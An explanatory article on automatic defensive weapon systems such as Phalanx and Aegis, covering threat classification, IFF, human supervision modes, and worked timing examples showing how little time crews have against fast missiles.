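# Automatic defensive systems on fighters, bombers and warships: how they work, why they outpace people, and how they go wrong

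## What an automatic defensive system does

An automatic defensive system detects an object approaching a ship or an aircraft, works out whether it is a threat, and responds with little or no action by the crew. Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory invented the first one for air defence, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. By 2017 at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems on land or at sea, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

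People call three kinds of system "automatic". Some fire guns or missiles by themselves. Others release decoys or jam an enemy's radar by themselves. In the third kind, the computer only assembles a picture on a screen, and a person reads it and shoots. The crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* did this in 1988, when they mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking combat aircraft and shot it down.

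### One missile, one ship

A warship defending itself against a sea-skimming anti-ship missile, which flies a few metres above the water, must complete six steps: detect, track, classify, decide, fire and assess. These steps form the engagement chain, which officers also call the "kill chain". If the missile is supersonic, the ship has less than 30 seconds from the first chance of detection to impact, according to a U.S. Navy budget paper.

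A machine nearly always does the detecting. Radar sends out radio pulses and picks up their reflections. A passive receiver can also pick up transmissions from the attacker's own radar and compare them with a stored list of known emitters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chapter 1 Introduction*, a textbook for US naval officers, describes both methods. It also explains that the equipment must pick out the target from stray signals produced by rain, the earth's surface and the sensor's own circuits.

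A single reflection gives little more than the object's position. The computer combines repeated measurements into a track, a record of the object's position, speed and heading, and uses it to predict where a shell or an interceptor missile could meet the object. Tracking also keeps the antenna pointed at the object. The equipment repeatedly measures how far off target the antenna is pointing, and motors turn it to reduce the error.

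The next step is classification, which means deciding whether the track is a threat. In automatic operation, the computer compares the track with conditions that people set beforehand. Otherwise, an officer judges it in the combat information centre, the compartment from which the crew follows and fights a battle. In the textbook's worked example, the attacker is an aircraft carrying a missile, and the officer learns that the aircraft's radar has stopped searching and begun to follow a single target. The officer takes this as hostile intent under the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a crew may use force.

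Likewise, either a person or the machine may decide whether to respond. If several missiles arrive together, the computer usually ranks them. A close-in weapon system (CIWS), a short-range gun or missile mounting that engages threats that have passed the outer defences, generally engages the most imminent threat first. Even when a person gives the order to fire, the computer aims the weapon, and it sends some interceptors steering commands during flight. Finally, the sensors keep tracking the target to check whether it has fallen into the sea. If it is still coming, the ship must engage it again. According to U.S. Navy material, Phalanx, the American CIWS gun, can perform all these steps by itself.

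### Rules about speed and course

Most of these systems classify objects automatically by doing arithmetic on a few measured quantities. SIPRI found that air defence systems generally identify incoming threats by trajectory and velocity. Radars have improved, but the operating principle has stayed the same since the Mark 56. The Phalanx computer checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path leads to the ship, and how fast it is moving.

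A simplified version of such a rule uses elementary mechanics. Let **r** and **v** be the object's position and velocity relative to the ship. The object is closing if **r** · **v** < 0. If **v** stays constant, the object will come nearest after a time t = −(**r** · **v**)/|**v**|², at a distance d = |**r** + **v**t|. The system may engage if the object is closing, d is below a set limit, and the speed |**v**| is between a set minimum and maximum. The crew can adjust the speed limits by hand, but the rule does not adjust itself after harmless aircraft go past.

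None of those conditions depends on what the object is. Take an aircraft 5 kilometres away whose course will carry it 1 kilometre clear of the ship. If the limit on d is 200 metres, the aircraft fails the test and the system leaves it alone. If it then turns about 12 degrees towards the ship, for whatever reason, it passes the test on course. If its speed is also inside the band, the rule treats it the same way as a missile, even if it is friendly. Crews compensate by loading the flight paths of civil and friendly military aircraft into the system and marking out zones where it can safely engage.

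Some automatic weapons apply a more elaborate fixed rule. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes algorithms that compare a potential target's characteristics with a library of approved targets, which people choose in advance. If nothing in the library matches, the weapon does not attack.

A learned classifier instead gets its rule from examples. Engineers supply many labelled examples, such as radar returns, and a program adjusts its internal numbers until its labels agree with theirs. Nobody writes out the resulting rule, and it may be hard to state. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, expected this kind of identification to be the next step and hoped it would reduce mistakes, since about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. The same paper warns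 that AI was brittle in unexpected circumstances.

Russia may already have begun this step. Media reports from 2018 and 2020 describe AI in the control software of the Pantsir, a gun and missile system with a naval variant, but the technical details are not public. In the United States, a weapon must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). With a fixed rule, testers know that the same measurements will produce the same classification next year.

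### What a radio reply can prove

Identification friend or foe (IFF) helps show whether a craft is friendly, which speed and course alone cannot establish. A US Navy training chapter, *Radar System Interface*, divides the process into challenge, reply and recognition. An interrogator working with the radar sends a pair of pulses whose spacing encodes the type of question. A transponder on a friendly craft replies automatically, and the interrogating side must then recognise the reply as valid.

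The types of question, called modes, are identified by numbers and letters. RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe* explains that both airliners and military aircraft answer Mode 3, which air traffic controllers use, and that Mode C reports altitude. Mode 4 is encrypted. The United States designed Mode 5, which is also encrypted and for military use only, to replace Mode 4 and correct its known shortcomings, according to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office.

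A valid encrypted reply is good evidence of a friend. A Mode 3 reply is much weaker evidence of a civilian, because military aircraft use that mode too and pilots set its code by hand. Silence is even weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft may also fail to reply if its transponder is broken or if the pilot has switched it off to avoid detection by enemy listeners. This is why a pilot needs both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile" before shooting, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Just Like Top Gun* (2020). A "positive hostile" is separate evidence that the other aircraft belongs to the enemy.

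In practice IFF can confirm only friends, as SIPRI points out, so RF Cafe is half right to call Mode 4 the only true method of determining friend or foe. Mode 5 makes friends easier to confirm with a "lethal interrogation", a last query before firing that draws a reply even from a friendly aircraft flying silent, but it still cannot make a neutral or an enemy identify itself. CIWS mountings, which have the least time to react, rarely carry IFF equipment, so they may have only a track's speed and course to go on unless the rest of the ship has already identified it.

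### Destroying a threat or misleading it

Once a tracked object is classed as a threat, the ship or aircraft can try to destroy it or mislead it. Specialists call the first "hard kill", which uses guns and interceptor missiles, and the second "soft kill", which targets the missile's guidance. Jamming interferes with the missile's radar, while chaff (clouds of radar-reflecting strips) and flares (burning pellets that draw heat-seeking missiles) act as decoys. Most air defence systems rely on hard kill.

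Any classifier can miss a threat or raise a false alarm by treating a harmless object as a threat. The harm a false alarm does depends greatly on which of the two responses it triggers. Releasing chaff uses up some cartridges, while firing a missile may kill an airliner full of people.

Let p be the probability that a track is a real threat, L the loss if a real threat gets no response, and C the loss from responding to a harmless object. If we assume for simplicity that the response always works, responding is better when pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L). If wasting a decoy is a loss of a thousandth of the ship's value, the crew should release it once the probability passes about 0.1 per cent. If shooting down an airliner would be as bad as losing the ship, they should hold fire until the probability passes 50 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, and a crew that uses up its decoys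 on false alarms has none left for a real missile. But the gap between the two thresholds is wide enough that a designer can reasonably let a machine release decoys on evidence too weak to justify a shot.

American policy makes a similar distinction. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires extra approval from senior officials for many autonomous weapons. Automatic guns defending a crewed ship are exempt if an operator supervises them and they engage objects rather than people. Systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which seem to include jammers, are exempt even without supervision.

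### Modes and loops

A setting determines whether a person or the machine decides. In manual mode, a person classifies the track and orders the response, and the machine helps detect and aim. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a response and a person must approve it. In automatic mode, the system responds as soon as a track meets its conditions, unless a person stops it. Human supervision means that an operator watches the system in automatic mode and can stop it. The same equipment often has more than one mode. A 2017 paper from the think tank CNAS lists two for the US Army's Patriot missile system, semi-automatic and automatic.

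Much of the policy literature speaks of a "loop" instead. The Congressional Research Service matches the phrases to official American definitions:

- **Human in the loop:** the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Semi-automatic mode belongs here, and so does a homing missile that steers itself to a target its operator chose.
- **Human on the loop:** the weapon selects and engages targets itself, while an operator can monitor it and halt it. This is automatic mode with human supervision.
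- **Human out of the loop:** once somebody has activated the weapon, it selects and engages targets with no further human intervention.

Work classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if someone has chosen the target by the time a person activates it. An autonomous weapon chooses the target itself after a person activates it.

SIPRI reports that armed forces intend all air defence systems to work under human supervision, so the term "out of the loop" should rarely apply to them. But the supervisor's power to intervene may be limited. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, describe the operator of the French Crotale missile system as "on the loop", but with only a "time-restricted veto".

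Sources also disagree about how crews normally run these systems. SIPRI assumed that CIWS mountings normally run in automatic mode under supervision. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that a person normally controls Phalanx directly and switches it to automatic mode when there are too many threats to handle. Horowitz's account is probably the better guide to the US Navy, because he worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the American directive and SIPRI presented its view as an assumption, but it doesn't establish how other navies run their systems.

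Horowitz would drop the "loop" wording because it suggests continuous oversight, which even ordinary guided weapons lack. Recent usage supports his objection. US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes "human in the loop" systems as those in which a human initiates actions, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV and based on a review of the doctrine. Initiating actions does not necessarily mean approving each target. The official definitions may also change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

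### The main families

The naval systems below all have an automatic mode. Most of the dates and descriptions come from Watts and Bode, who worked from open sources and caution that published accounts of automation are vague and at times contradictory. Many of those accounts began as advertising. The U.S. Navy calls Phalanx the only deployed CIWS that performs the whole chain by itself, yet Thales, which makes Goalkeeper, advertises much the same ability. Aegis is a combat system, the computers and software that connect a ship's sensors to its weapons. Its date comes from Work, and the information about the limit on its automatic firing comes from SIPRI.

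| System | Platform | In service | What it can do without a human command |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK-630M gun | Warships of Russia and other navies | 1979 | Track, aim and fire |
| Phalanx gun | US and many allied warships | 1980 | Search, track, evaluate, fire and assess the result |
| Aegis combat system | US warships | 1980s | Select and engage targets; full automatic mode only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles |
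| Goalkeeper gun | Dutch, British and other warships | By 1988 | Go from surveillance to destruction, then select the next target |
| Kashtan-M guns and missiles | Russian, Chinese and Indian warships | 1992 | Detect and identify targets, share them among its mountings and engage |

Aircraft rely more on misleading the threat. Some bombers once carried radar-aimed tail guns, but modern combat aircraft usually carry a missile warning system. Its sensors detect an approaching missile, and the system can release chaff and flares or start jamming before the pilot reacts.

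## How many seconds there are, and how many people need

The argument for automatic firing depends on comparing the time an attacking missile allows with the time a crew takes to respond. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a US Navy article, describes the guns as made for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". But a simple human reaction takes about a quarter of a second, and a ship nearly always has far longer than that. If people are too slow, the delay must come from another part of the engagement chain.

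### The radar horizon

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything low and far away. From a height h, the horizon lies at a distance of √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. Air bends the waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by using a radius of about 8,500 km, four-thirds of the real one. With h in metres and the distance in kilometres, the expression becomes 4.12√h. The antenna and the missile each have a horizon, and the radar can first pick up the missile when the two meet:

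d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

Here h₁ is the height of the antenna and h₂ the height of the missile. For an antenna 20 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, d ≈ 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 1,000 m/s it takes 28 seconds, which agrees with the U.S. Navy's figure of less than 30 seconds for a supersonic missile.

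A taller mast helps only a little, because the formula uses the square root of the antenna's height. Raising the antenna from 20 m to 30 m adds about 4 km of detection range, which gives the crew 14 more seconds against the slower missile and 4 more against the faster one. The formula also assumes a standard atmosphere and a radar that can distinguish a small object from wave reflections as soon as the object clears the horizon, so detection may come later in practice.

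### From detection to the last useful shot

A crew can't spend all of those seconds deciding. Suppose the crew wants time for a second shot in case the first interceptor misses, with the second interception at least 2 km from the ship. Suppose also that the interceptor averages 1,000 m/s, that forming a track and launching takes 5 seconds, and that seeing whether the first shot worked and firing again takes 4 seconds. These round numbers are for illustration and don't describe any real system.

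For the 1,000 m/s missile, we can work backwards from the second interception. The missile and the interceptor fly at the same speed, so they meet halfway. To meet the missile at 2 km, the second interceptor must leave when the missile is 4 km away. The missile covers another 4 km during the assessment, so the first interception must happen at 8 km, and the first interceptor must leave when the missile is 16 km away. The missile reaches that point 11.6 seconds after crossing the horizon. Tracking and launching take 5 of those seconds, which leaves 6.6 for classifying the track and deciding to fire.

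| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to impact | 92 s | 28 s |
| Missile's distance at the latest first launch | 4.9 km | 16 km |
| Time from horizon to that launch | 76 s | 11.6 s |
| Left for classifying and deciding, with two shots | 71 s | 6.6 s |
| Left for classifying and deciding, with one shot | 78 s | 18.6 s |

The faster missile flies a little over three times as fast as the slower one but leaves less than a tenth as much time for judgement. The ship's own delays are the same length against both, so the faster missile travels more than three times as far during each delay. Keeping a second shot in reserve uses up about 8 seconds against the slower missile and 12 against the faster one.

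### Reacting, choosing and talking

The simplest human response is to press a button when something appears. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 adults in New Zealand press a mouse button whenever a bull's eye appeared on a screen. Their average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting equipment delays. Other large studies the paper lists found averages from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds, and slow computers may explain part of the spread. In 231 milliseconds a missile at 1,000 m/s travels 231 m, less than 1 per cent of the way from the horizon.

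The test conditions were favourable, because a new target appeared every second or two and the test took only about four minutes. People still missed about 3 per cent of the targets. A sailor may watch a screen for hours before anything happens, so reactions at sea are probably slower.

Choosing among several responses takes longer than making a single prepared one. In 1885, the German philosopher Merkel had people rest their fingers on ten keys, one for each of ten numerals, and raise the matching finger when a numeral appeared. Hick later used Merkel's data to show that response time grows with the logarithm of the number of choices, according to the review *Information Theory and Cognition*. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* gives the modern form of Hick's law as T = T₀ + *a* log N, where N is the number of alternatives, T₀ covers fixed delays such as moving the finger, and *a*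 sets how much time each doubling of N adds.

Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023), in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, ran a task of this kind with 200 young adults. Participants saw one, two or four rectangles and pressed the key matching the one where a plus sign appeared. Average response times rose with the number of rectangles, but all but a few people averaged under 450 milliseconds with one rectangle, 500 with two and 600 with four. Even if each doubling added 150 milliseconds, going from one option to sixteen would add only 0.6 seconds.

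Practice further reduces the time that extra choices add. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* notes that some researchers found the number of choices made no difference to well-trained people's reaction times. A navy can therefore drill its operators until choosing the right button adds almost no delay. But participants in all these experiments could plainly see what had appeared. A radar operator often can't tell whether a track is a missile, and practice in pressing buttons doesn't solve that problem.

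Talking takes longer than reacting. English speakers say roughly two and a half words a second. Even if nobody pauses to think, a ten-word report, a five-word order and a repetition of that order take about 8 seconds, which is longer than the 6.6 seconds in the example above.

On a US warship, between 10 and 20 people may be on watch in the combat information centre under a tactical action officer, who directs the fight. Ziezulewicz (2025) interviewed several current and retired officers about this work for *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*. Each person typically wears a headset with one voice circuit in each ear. Someone is usually talking to aircraft, while other ships in the group send their own assessments of the same tracks. The tactical action officer often does a "hook and look", selecting an unknown track and then working to identify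 it. A former destroyer captain said this is hard with a couple of aircraft and harder with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones.

The same officer said that sand and weather in the Red Sea also create false tracks, long streaks on the radar that look like something approaching at 780 knots (about 400 m/s) and then vanish. A real missile at that speed would take about 69 seconds to arrive from the 27.6 km horizon, and the crew would spend some of that time working out whether it was real.

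### Nine to fifteen seconds in the Red Sea

The best-known figures for a real crew come from Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US Fifth Fleet when the Houthi movement in Yemen began firing anti-ship ballistic missiles in late 2023. He spoke to CBS in January 2024, apparently when it visited the fleet's operations centre in Bahrain. CBS News' *Inside a U.S. Navy base protecting the Red Sea* describes that visit. The Palestine Chronicle quotes him as saying that a missile hits about 75 seconds after launch, and that a destroyer's captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot.

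Cooper repeated the 9 to 15 seconds on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that February. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, he puts the missile's speed at about 3,000 miles an hour (1,340 m/s), which is about 100 km in 75 seconds. The same programme gives some of these missiles a range of about 300 miles, which would take six minutes to cover at that speed. Cooper's 75 seconds therefore fits a ship fairly close to the launcher.

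A ballistic missile climbs so high that the radar horizon does not make this time short. At an altitude of 20 km, it would clear the horizon of an antenna 20 m above the sea from about 600 km away. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer *Mason*, told the programme that he could see the missiles one to two minutes out. His own decision took 9 to 15 seconds of that. Neither officer broke down the rest, but the ship has to track the missile, predict where it will come down and leave time for the interceptor to fly out.

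Commander Jeremy Robertson of the destroyer *Carney* gave reporters a slightly wider range of 9 to 20 seconds "from start to finish", according to Nieberg (2024), in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*. In that time the crew had to check whether the missile was inbound and whether the ship's weapons could reach it, then make sure that nobody was on deck where a launch could hurt them. Robertson may have been timing more of the process than Cooper was. All these figures are officers' estimates from interviews, and nobody has published logged times to compare them with.

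Still, they are evidence against the idea that people cannot decide so fast. By February 2024, *Mason* and three other American warships had shot down more than a dozen of these missiles. The captain had a narrow question to decide, the machine had already done the tracking, and the answer was usually clear. An active-duty officer told Ziezulewicz that something coming out of Yemen at a missile's speed is easy to recognise.

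The same performance would not be good enough against the fast sea-skimming missile in the example. If the captain took 9 seconds to decide, the second interception would not happen until the missile was about 1.4 km from the ship, and a delay of 15 seconds would leave no time for a second shot.

### Five seconds in the air

Aircraft can have even less time, and the horizon hardly matters for them. A short-range missile averaging 600 m/s arrives in 5 seconds when fired from 3 km away and in 2.5 seconds from 1.5 km.

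Suppose the aircraft's sensors need 1 of the original 5 seconds to detect the missile and confirm that it is approaching, which leaves 4. A pilot waiting for the alarm with a thumb on the right button could release decoys in about half a second, but one who was flying low, talking on the radio or looking for a target would first have to take in the warning. If the pilot also looks outside for the missile and then chooses between turning and releasing flares, the delay could easily grow to 2 or 3 seconds, and decoys released that late may not have time to work.

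The case for automatic release is therefore a good one here, and a false alarm usually wastes only some cartridges. But much of the benefit comes from the sensor rather than the automatic release, because a pilot who has no missile warning system and does not notice the launch has no time to respond.

### Several missiles at once

When several missiles arrive together, an officer who judges them one after another must divide the available time among them. The 300 m/s missile left 71 seconds for judgement, enough to judge four to seven missiles at 9 to 15 seconds each. The 1,000 m/s missile left 6.6 seconds, too little for even one such decision if the ship is to fire twice.

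An attack meant to exceed a defender's capacity in this way is called a saturation attack. A computer that took a tenth of a second to classify a track could classify 66 in 6.6 seconds, but the ship would still have a fixed number of launchers and interceptors, and some interceptors need its radar to guide them. Robertson told Nieberg that the crew had used the ship's five-inch gun on some targets to save missiles.

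A crew can also save time by judging tracks as a group. An officer who decides that everything arriving from one direction above a certain speed is hostile makes one decision instead of seven. This resembles automatic mode, because the officer sets a condition that each track either meets or doesn't. The main difference is that the officer sets it while watching the attack, instead of days or weeks earlier.

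Recent attacks have mostly been large but spread over hours. According to Task & Purpose, *Carney* faced 15 drones and four cruise missiles over nine hours on October 19, 2023, an average of one every 28 minutes. An American official said they were heading for Israel. On December 26 the destroyer *Laboon* and carrier aircraft shot down 17 weapons over ten hours, an average of one every 35 minutes. Averages can hide clusters, and two missiles arriving ten seconds apart would matter more to a crew than the daily total.

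The Houthis attacked US Navy warships 170 times in 15 months, Cooper said in remarks that Defense One (2025) reported, or about once every three days across the whole force. The pace was higher in the 2026 war with Iran. The destroyer *Frank E. Petersen Jr.* warded off scores of missiles and drones in 40 days of combat, according to *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* (Hlad, 2026), though that could still mean only a few a day. The published record therefore has much more evidence of crews coping with long campaigns than of crews coping with a dozen fast missiles in the same minute.

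### Where automation gains most

Machines already do the tracking and aiming, so the open question is what else to hand over to them. Based on the time available, the answer is slightly unexpected.

If better automation cuts the assessment after the first shot from 4 seconds to 2 in the 1,000 m/s example, the first interception can happen at 6 km instead of 8, and the first interceptor can leave when the missile is at 12 km instead of 16. The crew then has 10.6 seconds to classify the missile and decide, up from 6.6. The gain is twice the time saved in assessment because the missile and the interceptor are closing on each other. The new total is just within the 9 to 15 seconds that captains managed in the Red Sea, and the machine still doesn't fire by itself.

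Faster classification would help too. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon is looking for AI that can reduce the confusion of missile defence. A program that identified a track in half a second would leave an officer most of the 6.6 seconds to approve the shot. But approval adds little if the officer has no time to check the identification, so faster classification keeps a person in charge only if that person gets some of the time saved.

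People also have enough time more often than the supersonic case suggests. In a report carried by KION, a junior officer in the combat information centre of the destroyer *Gravely* said the crew could have seconds or minutes. By the formula, a drone flying at 50 m/s and a height of 100 m comes over the horizon at about 60 km, some 20 minutes away. A small drone may not show up on radar until it is much closer, but even at 15 km it is five minutes away.

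Those slow objects are also harder to identify. Drones "just act like airplanes", the active-duty officer told Ziezulewicz, so one could be mistaken for a friendly aircraft. A ballistic missile is easy to recognize by its speed, but it leaves a crew far less time than a drone does. A shortage of time is therefore a weak reason for firing automatically at slow objects, which are the ones where a person's extra checks are most useful. Crews can still make mistakes when they have time. The crew of *Vincennes* had minutes before they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, and so did the crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg* before they shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024.

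### Buying time

The most effective way to get more time is to raise the radar. By the formula, a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m has a horizon of about 235 km for a missile flying at 5 m. If the aircraft is above the ship, the warning time increases from 92 seconds to 13 minutes for the 300 m/s missile, and from 28 seconds to nearly 4 minutes for the 1,000 m/s one. Even a helicopter at 300 m would extend the horizon to about 81 km. These are upper limits, since the radar must also be powerful enough to detect something so small at that distance.

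The US Navy used carrier fighters this way in the Red Sea in 2024, as airborne sensors that helped ships track incoming missiles and drones, according to Osborn, in *Ocean Warrior Defenses*. The aircraft must send its data to the ship quickly and accurately. An interceptor that needs the ship's own radar for guidance still can't engage until the missile crosses the ship's horizon. But the crew can finish classifying and deciding before then, so all 11.6 seconds in the fast example would be left for tracking and launching.

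Better settings and software can also recover time that a ship loses to clutter and slow tracking. During the Red Sea campaign, specialists in San Diego helped crews adjust their radars and tactics on the spot. Defense One reported that Cooper told a conference in 2025 that this would have been unimaginable a few years earlier. Taylor (2026) reported in *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* that by April 2026 the Navy was sending software improvements to ships already at sea. The official in charge gave defence against drones as his main example. Neither account gives the number of seconds saved.

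Crews can also make some decisions before an attack. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group in the Red Sea, told *60 Minutes* that an attack often came 5 or 10 minutes after his ships detected a surveillance drone. That is enough time to clear the deck and bring everyone to their stations, which removes one of the checks that Robertson's crew had to fit into their 9 to 20 seconds. The crew still has to determine whether a particular track is hostile.

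None of these measures helps once a missile has got past the outer defences. In January 2024 a Houthi missile came within a nautical mile of *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it, according to *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Ziezulewicz, 2024). A missile flying at 300 m/s covers a nautical mile in about 6 seconds, which is less than the 8 seconds a short spoken report, an order and its repetition would take.

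## Close-in guns and missiles on ships

Navies began building close-in weapons like the gun on *Gravely* after October 1967, when Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* off Port Said with Soviet-made missiles. Until then, fleet air defence had concentrated on piloted aircraft, according to a former US sailor's essay on NavWeaps, a naval weapons reference site. Small, low-flying missiles posed a different problem, and small countries could afford them. The US Navy's close-range defence against them was Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with its own radars and computer, which entered service in 1980.

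Nearly everything the Phalanx gun needs is inside its mounting. The ship supplies electricity, cooling water and its own heading. The naval history blog Naval Gazing points out that a navy can therefore fit Phalanx to almost any vessel, including supply ships. The gun can also keep working when other equipment on the ship has failed, but its computer may lack information already available elsewhere on the ship.

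### One Phalanx engagement

The upper of the mounting's two radars searches for targets. It turns 90 times a minute, so it picks up an object once every two-thirds of a second. In that time a missile flying at 300 m/s travels 200 m, and one at 1,000 m/s travels nearly 700 m. The computer starts tracking an object at a range of about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km).

It then checks whether the object is approaching, and applies its rules on course and speed. According to NavWeaps, the course rule tests whether the object could manoeuvre to hit the ship.

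Because the gun's computer checks whether an object could turn and hit the ship, it treats more passing aircraft as threats than it would if it only projected their current course. The exact formula isn't public, but simple geometry gives an idea of it. An object with speed v and sideways acceleration a turns in a circle of radius r = v²/a. If the ship is at distance D and the object's course points away from it by an angle θ, the object can still turn and hit the ship as long as D ≥ 2r sin θ. Suppose the computer is set to treat everything it tracks as able to turn at ten times the acceleration of gravity. At 300 m/s the radius is then about 920 m, so an object 5 km away could reach the ship from any closing course, and even an aircraft due to pass a kilometre clear of the ship would count as a possible threat.

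The computer ranks up to six threats. When the most urgent one is about 8 km away, the mounting swings towards it and the lower radar takes over. This tracking radar covers a much smaller patch of sky but measures the target's position far more precisely, which is necessary for aiming the gun.

Published accounts differ on the range at which the gun opens fire. Some give about 2 km, while NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* gives 3,600 m for the version introduced in 1988. The same page gives the gun's maximum effective range as 1,490 m. These figures may all be right, because the missile keeps approaching while the rounds are in flight. If the rounds average 900 m/s, they take about 1.7 seconds to travel 1,490 m. To hit at that distance, the gun must fire when a 300 m/s missile is 2 km away, or when a 1,000 m/s missile is 3.1 km away. According to the former sailor's essay, the software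 may choose the range.

Once the gun is firing, the tracking radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target. The computer measures the angle between the two and moves the gun to reduce it. A miss of 3 m at 1,500 m is an angle of about a tenth of a degree. This correction removes steady errors, whether from wind, a worn barrel or a misaligned radar, but not the random scatter between rounds, which is one reason to fire so many.

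FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, a reference page from 2003, calls this arrangement "closed-loop" fire control. The former sailor says the third round is usually on target. If so, the correction can't be the reason, because at 75 rounds a second the third round leaves less than three hundredths of a second after the first, when the first has flown only about 30 m.

The rounds are solid metal with no explosive. They either set off the missile's warhead or damage its body so badly that the airflow tears it apart. The computer therefore treats a target as destroyed if it disappears from the radar, or if its speed and direction change abruptly as it breaks up. The gun then stops firing or turns to the next threat. It needs to stop promptly because a full drum of 1,550 rounds lasts only about 21 seconds. This assessment can go wrong. In a 1989 exercise, a Phalanx on the US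 ship *El Paso* fired again at a drone that was already falling, and its rounds killed an officer on another ship.

### The last eight kilometres

In the table, the tracking radar takes over at 8 km and the gun opens fire at 2 km. The rounds are again assumed to average 900 m/s.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Handover to impact | 27 s | 8 s |
| Handover to opening fire | 20 s | 6 s |
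| Opening fire to impact | 6.7 s | 2 s |
| Missile's distance when the first rounds arrive | 1.5 km | 0.95 km |
| Time left after the first rounds arrive | 5 s | about 1 s |

An operator has 20 seconds against the slower missile, which is long enough to look at the console, hear a report and stop the gun. The faster missile leaves only 6 seconds, and a short report, an order and its repetition take 8. To stop the gun in that time, a person must already be watching it and have the authority to act alone.

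Waiting for approval also lets the missile get closer. If the computer recommends firing when the missile is 2 km away and the operator takes one second to agree, the first rounds meet the slower missile about 1.3 km from the ship, over 4 seconds before it would hit. They meet the faster one less than 500 m from the ship.

A hit that close may not save the ship. Wreckage with no lift takes about a second to fall 5 m to the sea. Ignoring air resistance, wreckage from the slower missile travels 300 m in that second and wreckage from the faster one travels 1 km. Light fragments slow down quickly, but an engine or an unexploded warhead keeps much of its speed. In a 1983 exercise, a Phalanx hit a drone, and debris bounced off the sea into the frigate *Antrim* and killed an instructor on board.

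Opening fire at 3.1 km helps because the first rounds then reach the faster missile at about 1.5 km, but the gun still has only about half a second to break it up before the wreckage is close enough to reach the ship. Kunstmann's phrase about responses that exceed human reaction times fairly describes this case. It fits the subsonic missile much less well, because a person has time to approve the shot.

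### What the crew sets and what it can stop

The crew makes most of its decisions before anything appears on the radar. For the gun to fire by itself, someone must have loaded it, switched it on and put it in automatic mode. When two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate *Stark* in 1987, its Phalanx was on standby and never fired. The operator can also adjust the speed limits the system uses to identify threats. Software and mechanical stops keep the gun from firing into the ship's own structure.

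Phalanx has manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes, according to The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737*. If a distracted or confused operator does nothing, Phalanx is more likely to fail to engage a real threat in semi-automatic mode, and more likely to fire on a false alarm in automatic mode.

During an engagement, the operator can override the computer and make the gun abandon a target. The main control panel is in the combat information centre, and a second panel near the gun is for checking the equipment. Early mountings had a crew of three, but later ones may have only one person at the monitoring station, so supervision can depend on that sailor's attention.

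An override can't stop rounds that are already in the air. If an operator takes half a second to react, the gun fires about 37 more rounds, and rounds fired at a target 1.5 km away take more than a second to reach it.

Some of these choices are no longer made at the gun. In a later version that FAS describes, the ship's command system controls the mounting's sensors, its mode and its doctrine, which is the set of rules for how it treats different tracks. On such a ship, the officers who write the ship-wide rules also decide much of what the close-in gun will do.

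### Friendly aircraft and the missing IFF check

The NavWeaps essay states that Phalanx does not recognise an IFF reply from a friendly aircraft, and that whether it engages depends only on its threat software. The author served in the US Navy, but the essay dates from 2009 and is not an official document. The FAS description is consistent with the claim but does not prove it. It lists functions from search to ceasefire, with no separate step for identifying friends.

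Two videos seem to support the claim, but they show only that the gun will point at harmless aircraft, which it might do even if it could read their replies. In one, sailors on an amphibious ship laugh and tell their Phalanx "no" as it follows a passing Boeing 737. In the other, described in Jalopnik's *Watch As This Phalanx Close-In Weapon System*, an unloaded gun on the USS *Germantown* tracks a US Marine Harrier jet making a high-speed run at the ship. Neither gun fired, and aiming at an aircraft comes well before shooting at it. The *Germantown*'s crew may also have wanted their gun to track the Harrier for practice.

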